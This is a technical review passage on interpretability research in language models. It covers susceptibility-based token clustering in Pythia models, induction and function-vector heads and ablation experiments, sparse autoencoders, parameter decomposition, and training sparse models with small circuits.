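Clustering also fits their theory better. If tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar rows, they should lie close together, whether or not the groups are orthogonal. To test this, Gordon and colleagues link each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, giving closer neighbours stronger links. They then look for sets of tokens $S$ with low conductance:

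$$\operatorname{Cond}(S) = \frac{w(S,\bar S)}{\min\big(\operatorname{vol}(S),\,\operatorname{vol}(\bar S)\big)}$$

Here $\bar S$ contains all the other tokens, $w(S,\bar S)$ is the total strength of the links between the two sets, and $\operatorname{vol}(S)$ is the sum of the strengths of all links at each token in $S$. If a set has a volume of 1,000 and the links leaving it have a total strength of 200, its conductance is 0.2. A random 1 per cent of the tokens would have a conductance of about 0.99.

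The search starts from a random token and ranks the others by how often a random walk from that token visits them. It cuts the ranking where conductance is lowest. If the resulting set includes nearly every token the walk reached, the starting point was in the dense main body of the data, so the search discards those tokens and starts again elsewhere. It also rejects sets of fewer than 20 tokens.

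This gave 510 clusters with an average of 976 tokens each. If they don't overlap, they cover about 64 per cent of the data. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90 per cent of the tokens. The same token can fall into different clusters depending on its use. An opening bracket after a function name, as in "f(x)", is in one cluster, and an opening bracket before a multiple-choice option, as in "(a)", is in others. Different tokens with the same use can share a cluster, as "will", "must", "should" and "would" do after a subject.

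Gordon and colleagues tested whether the loss matters to this result by repeating the analysis with plain Gaussian noise in the weights instead of samples from the local posterior. PC1 rose to 87 per cent of the variance, the number of clusters fell to 288, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer separated. The posterior clearly adds information, but noise alone still produced more than half as many clusters as the posterior did. The sampling settings may partly explain this. With $n\beta = 3$ and $\gamma = 300$, the loss constrains the weights at least as strongly as the artificial pull only in directions with a curvature of 100 or more, a threshold ten times that for the sixteen-head model.

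Switching from principal components to clusters loses information, because a principal component pairs tokens with heads, while a cluster is only a set of tokens. Averaging the rows in a cluster gives a profile over the model's components, but it doesn't show how those components are connected. The 510 clusters are therefore good evidence that the responses distinguish many kinds of text in a model with feed-forward blocks, but they provide very little evidence about circuits.

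### Up to 1.4 billion parameters

Gordon and colleagues tested whether the clusters were peculiar to the small Pythia-14M by measuring susceptibilities for the same tokens in five larger Pythia models. They kept the original clusters and recalculated their conductance using the new distances. Conductance stayed well below 1 in every model up to 1.4 billion parameters, compared with about 1 for random sets.

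The models share a tokenizer and training data, so this persistence could come from the text as much as from a common mechanism. Tokens that appear in nearly identical contexts, such as the opening words of generated mathematics problems, would probably stay close together in any model that predicts them well.

Searching for new clusters in the larger models was less successful:

| Size of Pythia model | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
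|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters found | 510 | 358 | 254 | 311 | 241 | 249 |
| Components measured | 32 | 56 | 56 | 158 | 410 | 410 |

A larger model presumably distinguishes more patterns than a smaller one, so the falling numbers suggest that the method becomes less sensitive as models grow. Gordon and colleagues offer three possible causes: sampling is harder with more weights, distances are noisier with more columns, and responses to many patterns at once may blur the groups. Most of the patterns they found in the larger models had already appeared in Pythia-14M.

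The computation also grows quickly with model size, because every component needs its own sampling run. With the reported settings, Pythia-14M takes about 700,000 sampling steps, while Pythia-1.4B takes about 26 million, and each of those steps runs on a model a hundred times larger. Gordon and colleagues used 16 H200 processors for Pythia-14M and 40 for each of the two largest models, and every experiment finished within five days. They did not log the exact processor time, but for Pythia-1.4B it was at most 4,800 processor-hours.

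Timaeus, the research group that developed susceptibilities, was optimistic about scale in its review *Timaeus in 2024*. It had estimated local learning coefficients in models with billions of parameters, and its rule of thumb was that anyone who can train a model can also sample from its local posterior. That rule covers one sampling run, but a response matrix for a model with thousands of heads needs thousands of runs, unless researchers group the heads or measure only some of them. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet demonstrated the method on a frontier model.

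### Induction heads at a billion parameters

Attention scores and ablation need much less computation. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) combines them in a three-step procedure and applies it to models of different sizes. The smallest has 51 million parameters, and the largest, OLMoE, has 7 billion but uses about 1 billion for any one token. The others are a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, three Pythia models and OLMo 1B.

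The first step looks for heads whose output varies with the text. Xu records a head's output at one position in many texts, stacks the outputs into a matrix and computes its singular values $\sigma_i$. The participation ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

A head that always writes along the same direction has a ratio of 1, and one that uses 20 directions equally has a ratio of 20. Adding up the ratio's excess over 1 across training snapshots gives higher scores to heads whose output stays varied for a long time.

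A high ratio in the first step doesn't show what a head does, so the second step measures attention patterns. For induction, Xu divides a head's attention to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence by a baseline for other positions, and keeps heads with a ratio of at least 50. The printed formula uses uniform attention as the baseline, which would limit the ratio to about 255 in a 256-token text. But Xu reports ratios of up to 98 million for previous-token heads, so the calculation presumably divides by the average attention the head actually gives to other positions. In a 256-token text, a ratio of 50 would then mean that roughly a sixth of the head's attention is on the right token.

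In the third step, Xu zero-ablates the selected heads together and compares the result with ablating the same number of random heads in the same layers. The test uses 2,000 sequences in which a random pair of tokens occurs once and its first token then appears again at the end. These are the shares of correct answers for the three largest models:

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
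| Induction heads selected | 3 of 128 | 3 of 256 | 4 of 256 |
| Intact model | 4.05% | 1.00% | 4.80% |
| Without the induction heads | 0.25% | 0.05% | 0.00% |
| Without the previous-token heads | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.30% |
| Without random heads | 4.40% | 2.20% | 1.30% |

The results fit the two-layer account, in which induction needs both kinds of head. But they are weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, because the intact models hardly ever answer correctly. OLMo's correct answers fall from 20 to one. In OLMoE, removing four random heads does almost three quarters as much damage as removing the induction heads, which Xu attributes to other induction-related heads in the same layers. A test of OLMoE on ordinary web text is more convincing, because the induction heads there have 7.5 times as much effect on accuracy as random ones.

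The evidence for the previous-token heads has two further problems. In OLMo and OLMoE, some heads were selected for both the previous-token and induction groups, so removing the previous-token heads also removes part of the induction group. Only Pythia 1B has no overlap. Both experiments also use the same controls, but the previous-token groups contain eight or nine heads and should have had their own.

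An appendix shows how much a single random control can mislead. Using a lower threshold, Xu removed random sets of heads from Pythia 1B with nine different random seeds. One set raised accuracy from 4.05 to 36.05 per cent, while the other eight gave accuracies between 0.65 and 28.30 per cent. Xu removed the most likely heads separately, but this did not explain the large rise. Some heads in this model apparently suppress induction. Baker and colleagues claim that multigram heads do so, but nobody has tested whether the two effects are related.

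The number of heads in the circuit depends on the threshold. In Pythia 1B, three heads have a ratio of at least 50 and six have a ratio of at least 30, but accuracy reaches zero only after Xu removes all eleven heads with a ratio of at least 10. In OLMo, two heads account for nearly the whole effect. In Pythia 410M it takes eleven, and only three of those were among the 30 heads ranked highest by participation ratio. That ranking, the first step, would therefore have missed most of the circuit, and Xu treats the participation ratio as a general sign of specialisation that can't identify a task by itself.

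### From induction heads to function vectors

Finding induction heads in a large model doesn't show that they matter as much there as in small models. Olsson and colleagues linked them to in-context learning, which they measured by how much easier tokens become to predict later in a text. Many researchers use the same term for a different ability, learning a task from examples in the prompt. A prompt might list ten pairs such as "hot: cold" and "up: down", then give "wet" for the model to complete. The model can't produce "dry" by copying if the word doesn't appear earlier in the prompt.

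Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compare induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output carries a compact representation of the task. To find function-vector heads, they average each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffle the answers in new prompts, so that the examples no longer show the task, and insert the average. A head scores highly if inserting its average makes the correct answer more likely.

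Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score with the top 2 per cent by function-vector score. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the other five. However, the typical function-vector head still ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so ablating one group could also damage the other mechanism. To avoid this, they ablated each group while leaving the top heads of the other intact.

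Removing function-vector heads sharply reduced accuracy on tasks learned from examples. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random ones. The gap between function-vector heads and induction heads widened with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model removing either group had a similar effect. But on Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though less clearly as models grew.

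This result concerns a different ability from the one Olsson and colleagues studied, so it doesn't refute them. But it shows that a conclusion about "in-context learning" in a small model may not apply to what people usually mean by the term in a large one. The comparison also somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose those heads by their causal effect on tasks similar to, but separate from, the ones in the final test, whereas they chose induction heads by attention to random tokens. Choosing induction heads by their causal effect on copying would be fairer.

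Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the other direction, and they suggest that induction helps a model learn the more abstract function-vector mechanism. A label such as "induction head" may therefore describe a head for only part of training, much as head 0:7 in the sixteen-head model completed words before it switched to brackets.

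### Features instead of heads

The best argument for studying heads is that each has its own attention pattern and weights, so a researcher can remove one without first training anything else. But the boundaries between heads come from the architecture, and a computation can cross them. In Pythia 410M, Xu found a head that attends mainly to the first token of the text, yet removing it alone cut performance on induction by half. One head in that model performs two functions, one of which is shared among eleven heads.

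Sparse autoencoders offer a smaller unit. An autoencoder learns to rewrite an activation $a$ as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$z = \operatorname{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training makes $\hat a$ close to $a$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry is a feature, and researchers name it after the text on which it is active. The autoencoders that Gordon and colleagues used for comparison turn 512 numbers from Pythia-70M's residual stream into 32,768 features.

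A feature counted as matching a cluster if it was unusually active on at least 80 per cent of the cluster's sampled tokens. By this test, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8 per cent) had a match, and most matching features were active on less than 5 per cent of tokens from other clusters. This match rate overstates the agreement between the two methods, because a susceptibility concerns the prediction of a token before the model reads it, while the autoencoder uses the activation at the token itself. A feature that simply detects opening brackets could match a cluster of opening brackets and be inactive on most other clusters. Clusters that separate two uses of the same token would be a stricter test.

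Kissane and colleagues (2024), as described by Barez and colleagues, trained autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers and found families of features that behaved in ways earlier research had attributed to induction heads. Barez and colleagues conclude that induction is easier to understand as a computation spread over many features than as the work of isolated heads. This is plausible for a head's output, since one feature might promote the rest of a name and another the next line of a list, even if the same head writes both.

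Features help less in explaining how the head finds the right position. Circuit Tracer, a tool from 2025, replaces a model's feed-forward blocks with sparse features and graphs how they affect one another on a single prompt, keeping the original attention patterns fixed. In the "Morvath" example, such a graph could show that information about "vath" moves from position 3 to position 12, but not why the head attends to position 3. Finding that position is the central step of induction, so a complete explanation still needs the head's queries and keys.

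### Components of the weights

Another approach, parameter decomposition, divides a model's weights instead of its activations. Barez and colleagues cite it among the attempts to rethink a model's basic units. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced one version, stochastic parameter decomposition, in 2025. It looks for simple pieces that add up to the model's weight matrices, with only a few needed for any one input.

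For an induction head in the sixteen-head model, the matrix $W_{QK}$ is a sum of at most 32 pieces of rank one:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{r=1}^{32} a_r b_r^{\top}$$

Some pieces of a head's matrix might compare the current token with the information written by a previous-token head, while others send attention to the first token when nothing matches. Ablating the head removes both functions. A good decomposition would let a researcher remove one and keep the other, and it could also group the matching pieces of heads 1:6 and 1:7 as parts of one mechanism. But the same matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways. As with the response matrix, choosing among them requires an extra assumption, here that each input needs few pieces.

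Researchers could compute susceptibilities for such pieces too, because the method works for any chosen set of weights. Gordon and colleagues already seem to have gone beyond heads. They used 56 components for Pythia-70M, which has only 48 heads. The other eight may be its six feed-forward blocks, the embedding and the unembedding.

### Training models to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues train models whose weights are mostly zero, which avoids the problem of dividing a finished model into parts. After each training step they keep only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training continues. In the sparsest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the weights remain. Each neuron then receives input from only a few others, so the circuit for a task can be a short list of individual connections.

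They checked these circuits by mean ablation. Removing a circuit destroyed the behaviour, and the circuit alone was enough to produce it. For induction, this approach would list the particular weights that carry the mark and test for a match, rather than state that one head reads from another. In a model with the sixteen-head design, keeping 1 per cent of the attention weights would leave about 330 per head, few enough to read one by one.

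Sparser models predict less well, though increasing model size partly makes up for this. At the same level of performance, a larger sparse model can have smaller circuits than a smaller one. Training sparse models takes much more computation than usual, and it is hard to keep circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

A circuit found this way belongs to the sparse model, and an ordinary model trained on the same text may use a different one. Gibson and colleagues found that two different circuits can reach the same optimal predictions. Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tune an existing language model until each head attends to only a few tokens, which keeps the result closer to the original. The model's performance hardly changes, and fewer components lie between one feature and the next. The model keeps its heads, and their attention patterns become much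 easier to read.
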